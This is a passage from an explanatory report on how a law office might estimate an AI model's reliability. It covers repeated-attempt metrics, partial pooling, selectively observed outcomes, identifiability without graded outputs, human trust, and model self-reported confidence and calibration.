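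How models rank can depend on whether they are scored on one attempt or several. On the difficult coding tasks of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%. With five runs per task, Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and Astra on 36, but Astra earned it on all five runs for 15 tasks and Opus 5.5 for nine. Someone who can check several attempts and keep a good one would do better with Opus 5.5. In other evaluations the two kinds of ranking nearly agree. Their correlation was 0.90 on *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming inside a game engine. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that the most accurate agent was also the most consistent.

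Inconsistency also depends heavily on the work. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 467 tasks that require long chains of software commands. Each model solved 85% to 92% of the tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5), but the share solved in all five attempts (pass^5) ranged from 42% to 86%. For the frontier models, pass^5 was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points lower than the single-attempt success rate (pass^1), while for the small GPT-5.4-mini it was 26.3 points lower.

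Rabanser and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Much of the conflict may come from how they define consistency. They score each case as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, so a case that fails all five runs scores a perfect 1, as does a case that always succeeds. A weak model can therefore score well by failing consistently, which does not raise its pass^k.

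The law office could easily mistake pass^k for the chance that the model gets k randomly drawn leases all right. Because the office will run the model once on each new lease, that chance is still R(T)ᵏ, whichever pattern of failure the model has. At 80% reliability, the model gets four leases in a row right 41% of the time in both columns of the comparison. pass^k measures success over repeated attempts at the same case, which matters when that case keeps coming back. An airline's agent may get the same refund request from hundreds of customers, and if it handles that request correctly only 80% of the time, it will keep causing complaints.

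### Borrowing from related tasks

When grading more outputs is impractical, the office can add a judge model's verdicts to the few outcomes it has, or it can use what it knows about similar tasks. Suppose it has graded only five of the model's attempts to extract rent review dates, and all were correct. The observed success rate is 100%, but five outputs are too few to establish that the true rate is that high. The office has also tested eight other extraction tasks on 20 leases each, with an average success rate of 85%. Partial pooling pulls the estimate for the new task from its own observed rate towards the average of the others.

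The strength of the pull depends on how much the tasks really differ. If the eight observed rates have a standard deviation of 11 points, some of that spread is luck, because 20 outcomes per task would produce a spread of about 8 points even if all the tasks were equally hard. Variances add, so the office subtracts the variance due to luck from the observed variance, which leaves a true standard deviation of about 8 points. A beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a rate, with that mean and spread carries the same weight as 17 successes and 3 failures. The pooled estimate for the new task is then

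(5 + 17) / (5 + 20) = 88%

The new task's own outcomes get a fifth of the weight in this estimate. After 47 successes in 50, they would get more than two thirds, and the estimate would be 91%. The estimate would be pulled more strongly toward the earlier tasks' average if their true rates were nearly equal, and only weakly if those rates ranged from 20% to 100%. With only eight tasks, the spread of true rates is uncertain. Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter distinguishes empirical Bayes, which uses the single best-supported value for the spread, from full Bayes, which accounts for the whole range of plausible values in the final interval. Full Bayes is safer here because relying on an estimate of the spread that is too small makes the pooling too strong.

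Partial pooling reduces error on average over tasks like those in the pool, but it can give a poor estimate for a task that doesn't belong there. Suppose rent review dates usually sit in handwritten side letters and the model's true rate is 50%. Two successes in five would be some evidence of the problem, but the pool would outweigh them. The pooled estimate would be (2 + 17) / 25 = 76%, and the calculated chance of a true rate below 50% would be 0.3%. The office can best protect itself by asking what makes the new task different before borrowing from the pool, and by grading more outcomes if the first few look unlike the pool's.

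### What three passed tests show

Programmers routinely trust a piece of code after it passes a few tests, and people who write prompts tend to do the same. In *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this trust is justified in each case. A symbolic program is ordinary code, whether a person or a language model wrote it. A prompt program is an instruction that a language model carries out afresh on each new input. The researchers chose 70 tasks that either kind could reasonably solve, such as recognising valid phone numbers or finding the rule behind a list of numbers. For each task, a language model wrote ten programs of each kind, making 700 of each, and the researchers ran every program on about 100 inputs.

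Most of the symbolic programs were either always right or always wrong. The success rates of the prompt programs were spread much more evenly, and many were just short of perfect.

This difference determines what we can infer from a few passed tests. Any program with success rate R passes three tests with probability R³, but the two kinds of program differ in which rates are likely before testing. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all symbolic programs are perfect and half are useless. A single pass then proves that a program is perfect. Suppose also that prompt programs are equally likely to have success rates of 100%, 90%, 70% and 0%. Three passes rule out only the 0% group, and the chance that the prompt is perfect rises from 25% to just 48%, because a 90% prompt passes three tests 73% of the time. Zheng and colleagues found the same contrast with the distributions they measured. After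 three passes, a symbolic program was almost certainly perfect, while a prompt program could easily have been a nearly correct one that passed by chance.

"Perfect" here means about 100 successes in 100, which by the earlier arithmetic is compatible with a true rate as low as 97%. The tasks also suited code because they had clear rules and inputs that a program can handle uniformly. A script that searches leases for notice periods might well work on one landlord's wording and fail on another's, so three passes would be weaker evidence that it is reliable. The prompts ran on fairly weak models, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. In a later part of the study, GPT-5-mini's success rates looked more like those of code than GPT-4o-mini's did. A few passes may therefore be stronger evidence of reliability with a current frontier model, but the study did not test one.

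Zheng and colleagues also built a form of partial pooling for prompts. Given a prompt and a few graded examples, their method searches a collection of past results for similar-looking questions. It finds the five prompts that behaved most like the new one on those questions and uses their success rates as the starting point. It gives less weight to past prompts whose results don't match the new outcomes, and counts each one as at most 40 outcomes. They tested the method on 60 prompt programs, using 200 further questions to establish each one's true success rate. It predicted success rates better than starting with no information or pooling the entire collection, even when the collection had nothing from the same subject.

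The method's weakness is that it finds similar questions by comparing their wording. Chemistry and engineering questions are worded alike, but the prompts' success rates on the two subjects had quite different distributions, so a method that uses results from one to predict the other starts from an inaccurate estimate.

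## Why outcomes are scarce and what their absence does to an estimate

Every method so far needs graded outputs, even if only three or five of them. Many users have none, or only a handful that they didn't choose. A law office may learn that a repair summary was wrong only when a tenant's lawyer writes to complain, and it may never hear about the other summaries.

### How outcomes go missing

Outcomes are often scarce because someone with the right skills has to judge each output, which can take nearly as long as doing the work. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified took more than 800 reviews by engineers just to find out whether the tests were sound. If a lawyer takes 40 minutes to check a repair summary against the full lease, collecting the 299 outcomes needed to support a claim of 99% reliability takes about 200 hours.

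Other outcomes arrive too late. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes advising a company that wanted to use machine learning to decide who should get very small loans. The company had to wait to see whether a borrower repaid before it could grade the decision to lend. Outcomes for Task A can take even longer, because a wrong notice period may do no harm until the tenant tries to leave, years after the model read the lease.

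Sometimes nobody records the outcome. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals an exercise that a large US software company had used in hiring. Working with an AI agent, they had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The dataset didn't show who had left, so they had to invent a substitute for that outcome. When the researchers gave an agent the whole exercise in a single prompt, it built the substitute from the same variables it later used for prediction. That is like labelling everyone who works more than 50 hours a week as a leaver, and then predicting who will leave from their working hours. The resulting accuracy of 90% or more measures only how well the agent recovered its own rule. Of the 15 participant notebooks that contained a trained model, 11 had this flaw.

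Outcomes also go out of date when the model changes. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from over 50 benchmarks into an index of general capability. It counted 17 models that took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. An office that always used the leading model and graded ten outputs a week would typically collect about 70 outcomes per model before switching. Even with no failures, 70 outcomes would support a claim of 95% reliability but not 99%.

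Most offices have a little more time than this suggests. Epoch AI counts any increase in the index as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. The leaders also come from several companies, so an office that stays with one vendor will see fewer changes. If it has reason to think the old and new models behave alike, it can also pool the old model's outcomes with the new model's first ones, as it would with outcomes from a related task.

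### Hiring without an agreed answer

In hiring, there may be no agreed answer to grade against. The employer never sees how the rejected candidates would have done, and competent recruiters disagree about who was better. Castleman, Shen and colleagues point out in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) that earlier studies compared models' choices with recruiters' ratings or past hires. A model that copied every mistake in those ratings or hires would get a perfect score. The researchers consider both standards poor because people also make biased and mistaken choices.

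The researchers worked around this problem by creating pairs of résumés in which one candidate is clearly better. They took 186 real job descriptions and had a language model list the required and preferred qualifications for each job, then write a basic résumé that met only the required ones. They created weaker candidates by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger candidates by adding the same number of preferred ones. The better résumé in each pair therefore had every relevant qualification the other had, plus at least one more. The model under test could pick either candidate or decline to choose.

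| Model | Correct when résumés differ by one qualification | Correct when they differ by three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% to 93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83% to 90% | 98% to 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% to 59% | 86% to 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% to 50% | 76% to 88% |

The ranges cover two sets of résumés, one written by Claude and one by Gemini. Most errors were refusals to choose. The researchers also tested the models on pairs of equally qualified candidates, where the right response was to decline. Most of the nine models picked someone in more than 10% of these pairs. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the method is more useful now than the scores.

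These percentages are success rates, but for a narrower task than screening applicants. Two real candidates usually each have something the other lacks, and the method has no right answer for such pairs. When Castleman and colleagues started from anonymised résumés posted on Reddit, the share of correct choices fell by 9 points on average. They treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for a valid screening tool.

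The law office could use the same idea for Task B by inserting a repair duty into a lease and checking whether the summary includes it. Omitting the duty would be a clear failure, but a model that included it might still mishandle the cross-references and old schedules in the office's real leases.

### Outcomes that come to light for only some cases

Even when outcomes exist, they may come from unrepresentative cases. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty and illustrated it with bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for their hearing only if the judge releases them. Someone evaluating a bail algorithm therefore has no outcomes for the defendants whom the judge jailed but the algorithm would have released.

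Released defendants who look similar on paper may be poor substitutes for the missing cases, because the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that no database records. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded reasons makes evaluations misleading. Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be biased when only selected patients get the definitive test for the disease.

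When its model and a loan officer disagreed about a loan, the lender that D'Amour advised could find out who was right only if the officer had approved it. Refused loans left no repayment record to check.

Now suppose the office's model writes 1,000 repair summaries in a year. Outcomes come to light for 200 of them, because a lawyer happened to reread the lease or a tenant complained, and 180 of the 200 are good. The observed success rate is 90%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 85% to 93%. But that interval allows only for the luck of a random draw, and nobody drew these 200 at random. The success rate over all 1,000 summaries is

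R = s × p + (1 − s) × q

Here s is the share of summaries with a known outcome (0.2), p is the success rate among them (0.9), and q is the success rate among the other 800. If all 800 are bad, R is 180 / 1,000, or 18%. If all 800 are good, R is 980 / 1,000, or 98%. The width of this range is 1 − s, so 2,000 outcomes from 10,000 summaries would not narrow it. To narrow it without raising s, the office has to learn or assume something about the summaries whose outcomes it hasn't seen.

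| Assumption about the other 800 summaries | Success rate over all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 18% to 98% |
| At least half are good | 58% to 98% |
| Their success rate is within 20 points of the observed 90% | 74% to 98% |
| Their success rate is the same as the observed one | 90% |

The top row gives the worst-case bounds. Ben-Michael and colleagues, whose work D'Amour explains, derive bounds for problems like the lender's in much the same way. They first assume that every applicant the AI approved but the officers refused would default, then that every one would repay.

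*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses two assumptions to get a single number instead of a range. The first, "missing at random", is that among cases with the same recorded features, whether an outcome is known doesn't depend on whether it was a success. The second, "overlap", is that every kind of case has some chance of having a known outcome.

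Suppose 160 of the 200 known outcomes are for plain leases, and 152 of those summaries are good (95%). The other 40 are for amended leases, and 28 of those summaries are good (70%). If half of the 1,000 leases are amended, the estimate under the two assumptions is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%.

Both assumptions can easily fail. Tenants complain about bad summaries more than good ones, so outcomes learned from complaints are not missing at random, and the observed success rate is too low. Overlap fails if no lawyer ever rereads a certain kind of lease. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption when people's decisions determine which outcomes we see. For example, if every judge would jail a certain kind of defendant, the records contain no outcomes for such defendants.

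The office can avoid both assumptions by grading a random sample of 50 of the other 800 summaries. If 40 are good, the Wilson interval for q is 67% to 89%, which puts R between 72% and 89%, a range 17 points wide instead of 80.

Missing outcomes are less of a problem when the aim is to compare two ways of working. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to loan officers working alone and another 1,000 to officers who see an AI's advice. The officers working alone approve 600 people, of whom 540 repay. Those with advice approve 650, of whom 590 repay. Nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, so the trial doesn't show how often either group of officers was right. But random assignment makes the total number of people who would repay about the same in both groups, so the officers with advice must have wrongly refused about 50 fewer. Both groups had 60 defaults,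 so the advice helped. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming that an applicant's repayment doesn't depend on how the officer reached the decision or on what happened to other applicants.

### Two worlds with the same records

Now suppose the office learns no outcomes. It still has the leases, the summaries, the model's confidence scores and perhaps a second model's assessment of each summary. It might hope to work out the success rate from enough of this material.

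In two imagined worlds, the law has always let a commercial lease make the tenant responsible for structural repairs. In January, the law stays the same in one world, while in the other a new statute makes landlords responsible, whatever the lease says. Neither model can look up new legislation.

1. The leases are the same in both worlds. The model receives the same prompts, so it writes the same summaries with the same confidence, and the second model gives the same opinions.
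2. An estimate made without outcomes is a calculation from this material, so it gives the same number in both worlds.
3. Under the old law, say, 90% of the summaries are good. Under the new law, only 40% are.
4. The estimate is therefore wrong in at least one of the two worlds.

An estimate of 90% is right in one world and 50 points too high in the other. An estimate of 65% is 25 points off in both, which is the smallest possible worst-case error. Collecting more leases or running the model again doesn't help, because the new material would be the same in both worlds. Last year's outcomes don't help either, because the law was the same in both worlds then. Grading fifty randomly chosen summaries from January under the current law would show which world is the real one, because about 45 would be good in one and about 20 in the other.

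A judge model with access to a database of statutes would detect the change. This doesn't refute the argument, because the database adds information about what counts as correct, so the material is no longer the same in both worlds. An estimate made without outcomes may well be right in the office's actual world, but the office can't confirm that from the leases, outputs and scores.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a formal version for classifiers, which are models that choose from a fixed set of labels. The evaluator has inputs with their correct labels from a source distribution, such as last year's leases. From the target distribution, such as this year's leases, the evaluator has only inputs. To rule out any problem of small samples, suppose the evaluator knows both distributions perfectly:

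- pₛ(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs and correct labels in the source
- pₜ(x), the distribution of inputs in the target

Here y is the correct label, not the model's output. Accuracy on the target is identifiable when only one value is consistent with what the evaluator knows. Without further assumptions, this holds if and only if pₛ(x, y) and pₜ(x) determine pₜ(y | x), the probability that each label is correct for a given target input.

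For one direction of the proof, if only one pₜ(y | x) is possible, the evaluator can use it to calculate any classifier's accuracy. For the other direction, suppose two versions of pₜ(y | x) are possible and the labels are "tenant" and "landlord". A classifier could then answer "landlord" wherever "tenant" is more likely under the first version than under the second, and "tenant" wherever it is less likely. For example, if "tenant" is correct for 70% of a group of leases under the first version and 40% under the second, the classifier answers "landlord" and is wrong 70% or 40% of the time. Its overall error rate is higher under the first version, but both versions fit everything the evaluator knows, so the evaluator can't determine its accuracy.

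The proof uses a classifier chosen to make the two versions disagree. A particular classifier might have the same accuracy under both, but the evaluator would need more information to rely on that. The theorem also doesn't directly cover Task B, because a repair summary isn't a label from a fixed set. The lease-law argument does cover Task B, because it requires only that success depends on something missing from the material.

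Garg and colleagues discuss two common assumptions that make accuracy identifiable:

- **Covariate shift:** the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each correct label for a given input doesn't. Every kind of input in the target must also appear in the source. The evaluator can then reweight the source results by pₜ(x) / pₛ(x). The earlier correction for the share of amended leases is a simple case.
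- **Label shift:** the mix of correct labels changes, but the inputs that go with each label look the same as before. The evaluator reweights by pₜ(y) / pₛ(y), after working out the new mix of labels from the target inputs.

These assumptions can give different answers from the same records. Suppose half the leases last year required the tenant to repair the roof. Of those leases, 80% used a long-form clause, compared with 20% of the leases that required the landlord to do it. This year 68% of all leases use the long form, and a crude model always outputs "tenant".

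Under covariate shift, 80% of long-form leases and 20% of short-form ones still make the tenant responsible for repairs, so the model is right 0.68 × 80% + 0.32 × 20% = 61% of the time. Under label shift, 80% of tenant-repair leases and 20% of landlord-repair leases still use the long form. For the long form to make up 68% of all leases, tenant-repair leases must now make up 80%, so the model is right 80% of the time. The office can't choose between the two estimates without knowing why the long form became more common.

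Garg and colleagues built a method that often does well in practice, but they conclude that no single method, including theirs, can work for every kind of change.

### Evidence that doesn't need outcomes

Criterion and predictive evidence of validity need outcomes, but content and convergent evidence do not. In the lease-law example, the office could have excellent content and convergent evidence in both worlds. Its checklist could cover every repair clause, and its paralegal could agree with the judge model on every summary while both applied the old law.

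Demanding outcomes for everything would rule out much respectable science, including the psychological tests Cronbach and Meehl had in mind. They pointed out that a theory of anxiety, for example, predicts how anxiety relates to many other things, such as behaviour under stress. Scores that fit these predictions support an anxiety questionnaire, even though no single observation proves it right.

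Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Construct Validity*, a lecture for economists, propose a way to make this idea precise. The researcher lists several candidate measures of a concept, then states what any good measure should do:

- correlate by at least a set amount with related quantities
- correlate by no more than a set amount with quantities that should be distinct
- differ by at least a set amount between groups that should differ

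The researcher excludes any candidate measure that fails one or more of these restrictions, calculates the result of interest with each remaining measure, and reports the range of results.

For Task B, suppose the estimated success rate is 84% from a paralegal's checklist, 91% from a judge model, 95% from lawyers' satisfaction and 96% from the model's own confidence. The office expects a good measure to be lower for amended leases and for summaries that needed more corrections, and to depend little on a summary's length. If only the checklist and the judge model meet these expectations, the office reports a success rate of 84% to 91%.

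This would be better than picking one measure and hoping it is accurate. But the three kinds of restriction concern correlations and differences between groups, which don't depend on the overall level of the scores. If a judge gives every summary ten points too many, its correlations and group differences stay the same. Such evidence can therefore give much stronger support to the claim that the model does worse on amended leases than to the claim that it succeeds 90% of the time. To estimate the level, the office needs some graded outputs or another measure whose level it already trusts.

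Dell and Rambachan's approach requires the other quantities in the network to be credible too. Since "validation cannot recurse forever", they want at least some of these to be well-accepted measures constructed by a different method. They prefer a few well-measured restrictions to many poorly justified ones. They also warn that AI makes alternative measures so easy to produce that researchers may search through them as they once searched through statistical models. An example is an office that tries 20 judge prompts and reports the one with the best success rate.

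Indirect evidence is most valuable when nobody can check the concept directly. Nobody can directly check anxiety, and the same is largely true of who is the best candidate for a job. A lawyer can check a repair summary much more directly by comparing it with the lease, so the main obstacle for Task B is the cost of the lawyer's time.

### Satisfaction and trust

An office with no outcomes can easily ask its lawyers whether they are happy with the model, but their answers may have little to do with how often the model is right. In the employee-data exercise, Ma and colleagues found that participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied and found the work less demanding, but their notebooks did not get better ratings. Participants who left more of the work to the agent got further through the exercise, but their solutions were more often invalid. Someone whose notebook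 looks complete and shows 90% accuracy has good reason to be pleased with it, unless they understand how that figure was produced.

The study had only 20 participants, and it presents its findings as hypotheses. With so few participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and quality.

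A larger experiment shows that people can misjudge an AI's accuracy even when they see how well it does. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted its outputs to fix its accuracy on each task. Participants repeatedly estimated that accuracy and chose whether to accept the AI's output or act on their own.

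Participants' beliefs carried over from one task to the next. If a participant's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was typically 3 to 4 points higher. A lawyer who has watched the model do well on notice periods may start out too optimistic about repair summaries. Some carry-over is reasonable when success rates on different tasks are related, as in partial pooling, but in this study the AI's accuracy on one task did not predict its accuracy on the next.

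Participants also changed their minds too slowly, at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose a lawyer believes that the model gets 80% of summaries right, as firmly as if she had seen 8 successes and 2 failures. She then sees 5 successes and 5 failures. Under Bayes' rule, her estimate should fall to (8 + 5) / 20 = 65%, but if she moves only half as far, it falls to 72.5%.

Biswas and colleagues found that these beliefs were the main influence on whether people accepted the AI's output. The share of summaries that lawyers accept without changes is therefore also a poor substitute for outcomes. A high share may mean that the summaries are good, or that the lawyers formed a high opinion of the model from its work on some other task and have seen too few outcomes since to correct it.

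## Asking a model to judge its own answers

A model's confidence in its answers would be the same in both lease-law worlds, so it can't guarantee a correct estimate of the success rate. It may still be accurate on many of the tasks an office has, and it takes almost no effort to collect. Its accuracy depends on how the evaluator asks for it and, even more, on the task.

### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues turned self-evaluation into a multiple-choice question. For the notice period in a lease, their method would have three steps:

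1. The model answers the question. The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 1, which means that the model picks each piece of text with the probability it assigns to that piece.
2. A second prompt repeats the question, presents the answer ("six months") as a proposed answer, and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False.
3. The evaluator reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the two options. If they are 0.72 for (A) and 0.08 for (B), P(True) is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90.

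The lettered options matter because the probability of a correct free-form answer is spread over many phrasings, such as "six months", "6 months" and "half a year". With letters, each answer's probability falls on one symbol. The same study found that large models were well calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions. They did much worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option, because they chose it too rarely, a problem that true-or-false questions avoid.

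The study used four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). All four were plain text predictors, without the further training that turns a model into an assistant. They judged their own answers on five tasks:

- trivia questions (TriviaQA)
- supplying a missing word in a passage (Lambada)
- arithmetic
- school mathematics problems with written solutions (GSM8k)
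- short Python programs (HumanEval)

P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt contained no graded examples. An office that averaged such values would tend to get an estimate near 50% whether or not the model was good at the task.

The models were better at judging answers written by people than at judging their own. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may be close to the limit of its ability to tell right from wrong, or that the model may be overconfident about them. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models.

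### Examples, extra samples and temperature

P(True) became reasonably well calibrated when the prompt included 20 examples, each with a question, a proposed answer and the correct verdict. AUROC changed much less. The models could already rank their answers to some extent, and the examples mainly moved P(True) closer to the observed success rates.

Showing the model more of its own answers also helped. The evaluator samples five answers, lists them in the prompt as brainstormed ideas, and asks whether a particular one is true. If four of the five are "six months" and one is "three months", the model can take that into account. Performance improved significantly on all three short-answer tasks but less on the mathematics solutions and programs, probably because two correct programs may have hardly a line in common, so comparing them reveals little. Repair summaries would probably have the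 same problem.

With these additions, P(True) was useful for choosing between answers. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. The Brier scores are harder to interpret. Small models had low (good) scores on the programming task because almost all of their programs failed, which is easy to predict.

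Chatbots usually get further training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes them more likely to produce outputs that people prefer. It can also push a model's probabilities towards 0 and 1. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained this way looked very miscalibrated, but that temperature scaling largely fixed this on three sets of questions. Temperature scaling raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. At the study's setting of T = 2.5, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.86 and 0.14. The researchers warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that this correction couldn't remove.

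### Asking for a number

Many commercial models don't show users the probabilities that P(True) needs. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried having the model write down its confidence, which researchers call verbalised confidence. Their basic prompt asks for the model's best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct, with no other words. They also tried several variations:

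- The model gives two or four guesses with a probability for each, and the evaluator keeps the guess with the highest probability.
- The model gives only its answer at first, and a second message asks for the probability.
- The model picks a phrase, from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", instead of a number. A survey of 123 people on social media supplied the probability that each phrase suggests.

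For comparison, they also asked each question ten times and used the share of samples that gave the most common answer as the confidence. The questions came from TriviaQA, from a set of science exam questions (SciQ), and from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The expected calibration errors for GPT-4 were:

| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
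|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One guess with a stated probability | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Two guesses with stated probabilities | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.315 |
| Four guesses with stated probabilities | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Phrases, using the survey's probabilities | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |

The paper is best known for finding that stated confidence often halves the calibration error. With a single guess, GPT-4's error fell that much only on TriviaQA, and on SciQ it fell by less than a tenth. GPT-4 needed four guesses to cut the error by more than half on the two harder sets.

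The idea of asking for several guesses comes from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering why they might be wrong. But the extra guesses didn't make GPT-4 much better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. Tian and colleagues measured this by plotting accuracy against the share of answers kept, starting with the most confident, and taking the area under the curve. With four guesses instead of one, the area fell from 0.622 to 0.619 on TruthfulQA and from 0.843 to 0.815 on SciQ. This suggests that the extra guesses mainly lowered the stated probabilities, which helps when they are too high. On TriviaQA, the probabilities were already about right with one guess, and asking for four slightly increased the calibration error.

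Small changes to the procedure also affected the error. With GPT-3.5, the error on SciQ was 0.234 when the model gave its answer and probability together, and 0.340 when it gave the probability in a second message. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help. The researchers also tried a version of P(True) on GPT-3.5, without examples, and it had a higher error than the basic prompt on all three sets. With Claude 1, however, agreement among samples had a lower error than stated confidence on both SciQ and TruthfulQA.

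### From single answers to a success rate

An office with no outcomes could run the model on 500 leases, average the 500 stated probabilities and use the result as its estimate of R(T). The ECE limits how far this average can be from the share of answers that are actually correct. Let c̄ be the mean confidence and p̄ the share correct. For each bin m, let nₘ be the number of answers, confₘ their mean confidence and accₘ the share of them that are correct. With n answers in total,

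c̄ − p̄ = Σ (nₘ / n)(confₘ − accₘ)

The ECE is the same sum with every difference made positive, so

|c̄ − p̄| ≤ Σ (nₘ / n)|confₘ − accₘ| = ECE

The two sides are equal when the model is overconfident in every bin or underconfident in every bin. In the earlier ECE example, 60 outputs scored 0.95 and 40 scored 0.70, for a mean of 0.85. The share correct was 0.74, so the mean was 11 points too high, which matches the ECE of 0.11. If the 40 outputs had scored 0.50, with the same 65% correct, the ECE would have risen to 0.15, but the mean would have been 0.77, only three points too high. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so the estimate of R(T) may be bad when the ECE is large, but it isn't necessarily.

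This argument only works if the ECE uses absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, but Tian and colleagues describe theirs as "(squared)". Their results fit the absolute version better. In their test of P(True) on SciQ, for example, the ECE and the Brier score after temperature scaling are both 0.309. If nearly every confidence is 1, the absolute ECE and the Brier score are both close to the share of wrong answers, while a squared ECE would be only about 0.10.

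For GPT-4 with one guess, the average confidence was therefore within 2.4 points of the observed success rate on TriviaQA, but it could have been off by as much as 20 points on SciQ and 35 on TruthfulQA. Suppose the office gets an average confidence of 90%. If its task is like TriviaQA, between about 88% and 92% of the outputs are correct, and with the costs assumed at the start, the office should check everything. If the task is like TruthfulQA, the share correct could be anywhere from 55% to 100%, which is too wide a range to decide whether to check everything. GPT-4 expressed much less confidence on TruthfulQA than on the other two sets, but its errors there show that the lower confidence wasn't a sufficient warning.

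Without outcomes, the office can't tell which of these cases it is in. Even a small ECE applies only to the answers that someone graded, and a random sample of 1,000 graded answers still leaves a sampling error of up to three percentage points either way.

An average of agreement scores estimates the reliability of a system that generates ten answers and uses the most common one. An office that runs the model once on each lease may get less reliable answers.

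### Where the outcomes came in

The basic prompt in Tian and colleagues' study can be used to get a confidence estimate without known outcomes, although the researchers needed outcomes to evaluate those estimates. Most of the improvements in both papers used outcomes as an input.

Kadavath and colleagues took their 20 examples, with correct verdicts, from the test set itself. An office could do the same only by grading 20 of its own outputs. The researchers also used a fixed prompt as an alternative, but it still contained six examples with verdicts, taken from outside the task being tested. Choosing a temperature of 2.5 also required known outcomes, because the evaluator has to compare the probabilities with the observed frequencies.

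Tian and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each set of questions, using a fifth of the questions at a time. That reduced GPT-4's error from 0.201 to 0.084 on SciQ and from 0.350 to 0.156 on TruthfulQA, but raised it from 0.024 to 0.038 on TriviaQA. They also replaced the survey's probability for each phrase with the share of answers that were correct when GPT-4 used that phrase, which cut the error on TruthfulQA from 0.241 to 0.082. But they calculated those shares from four fifths of the questions, about 650 graded answers. An office with that many outcomes could estimate R(T) to within about four percentage points by counting the correct answers.

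Tian and colleagues used judge models to decide which answers were correct by comparing each one with a reference answer. GPT-3.5's grades differed too often from a human grader's on TriviaQA, so GPT-4 graded that set and GPT-3.5 graded the other two. The two sets graded by GPT-3.5 also had the largest calibration errors. If GPT-3.5 marked some of GPT-4's correct answers wrong because of their wording, GPT-4 would look more overconfident than it was.

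### Newer models

The models in both papers are now obsolete. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 later ones, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Their average confidence in their chosen answers was 88%, and 79% of those answers were correct. An evaluator who used average confidence to estimate accuracy over the whole study would have overestimated it by nine points.

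On individual sets of questions, the models were overconfident on logic problems from the US law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, and underconfident on SciQ and reading comprehension, which were easy for them. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the exception. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. One explanation is that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

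The hard-easy effect makes a model's success rates on different tasks look closer together than they are. Suppose a model's success rate is 95% on notice periods and 60% on repair summaries, while its average confidence is 88% on the first and 78% on the second. From the confidence figures, the office would correctly conclude that the model is better at notice periods, but it would underestimate the success rate on notice periods by 7 points and overestimate the rate on repair summaries by 18.

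The same study included LifeEval, a test in which the correct confidence can be calculated exactly from official US life tables. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

| | Average stated confidence | Average real probability | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.037 |
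| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.150 |

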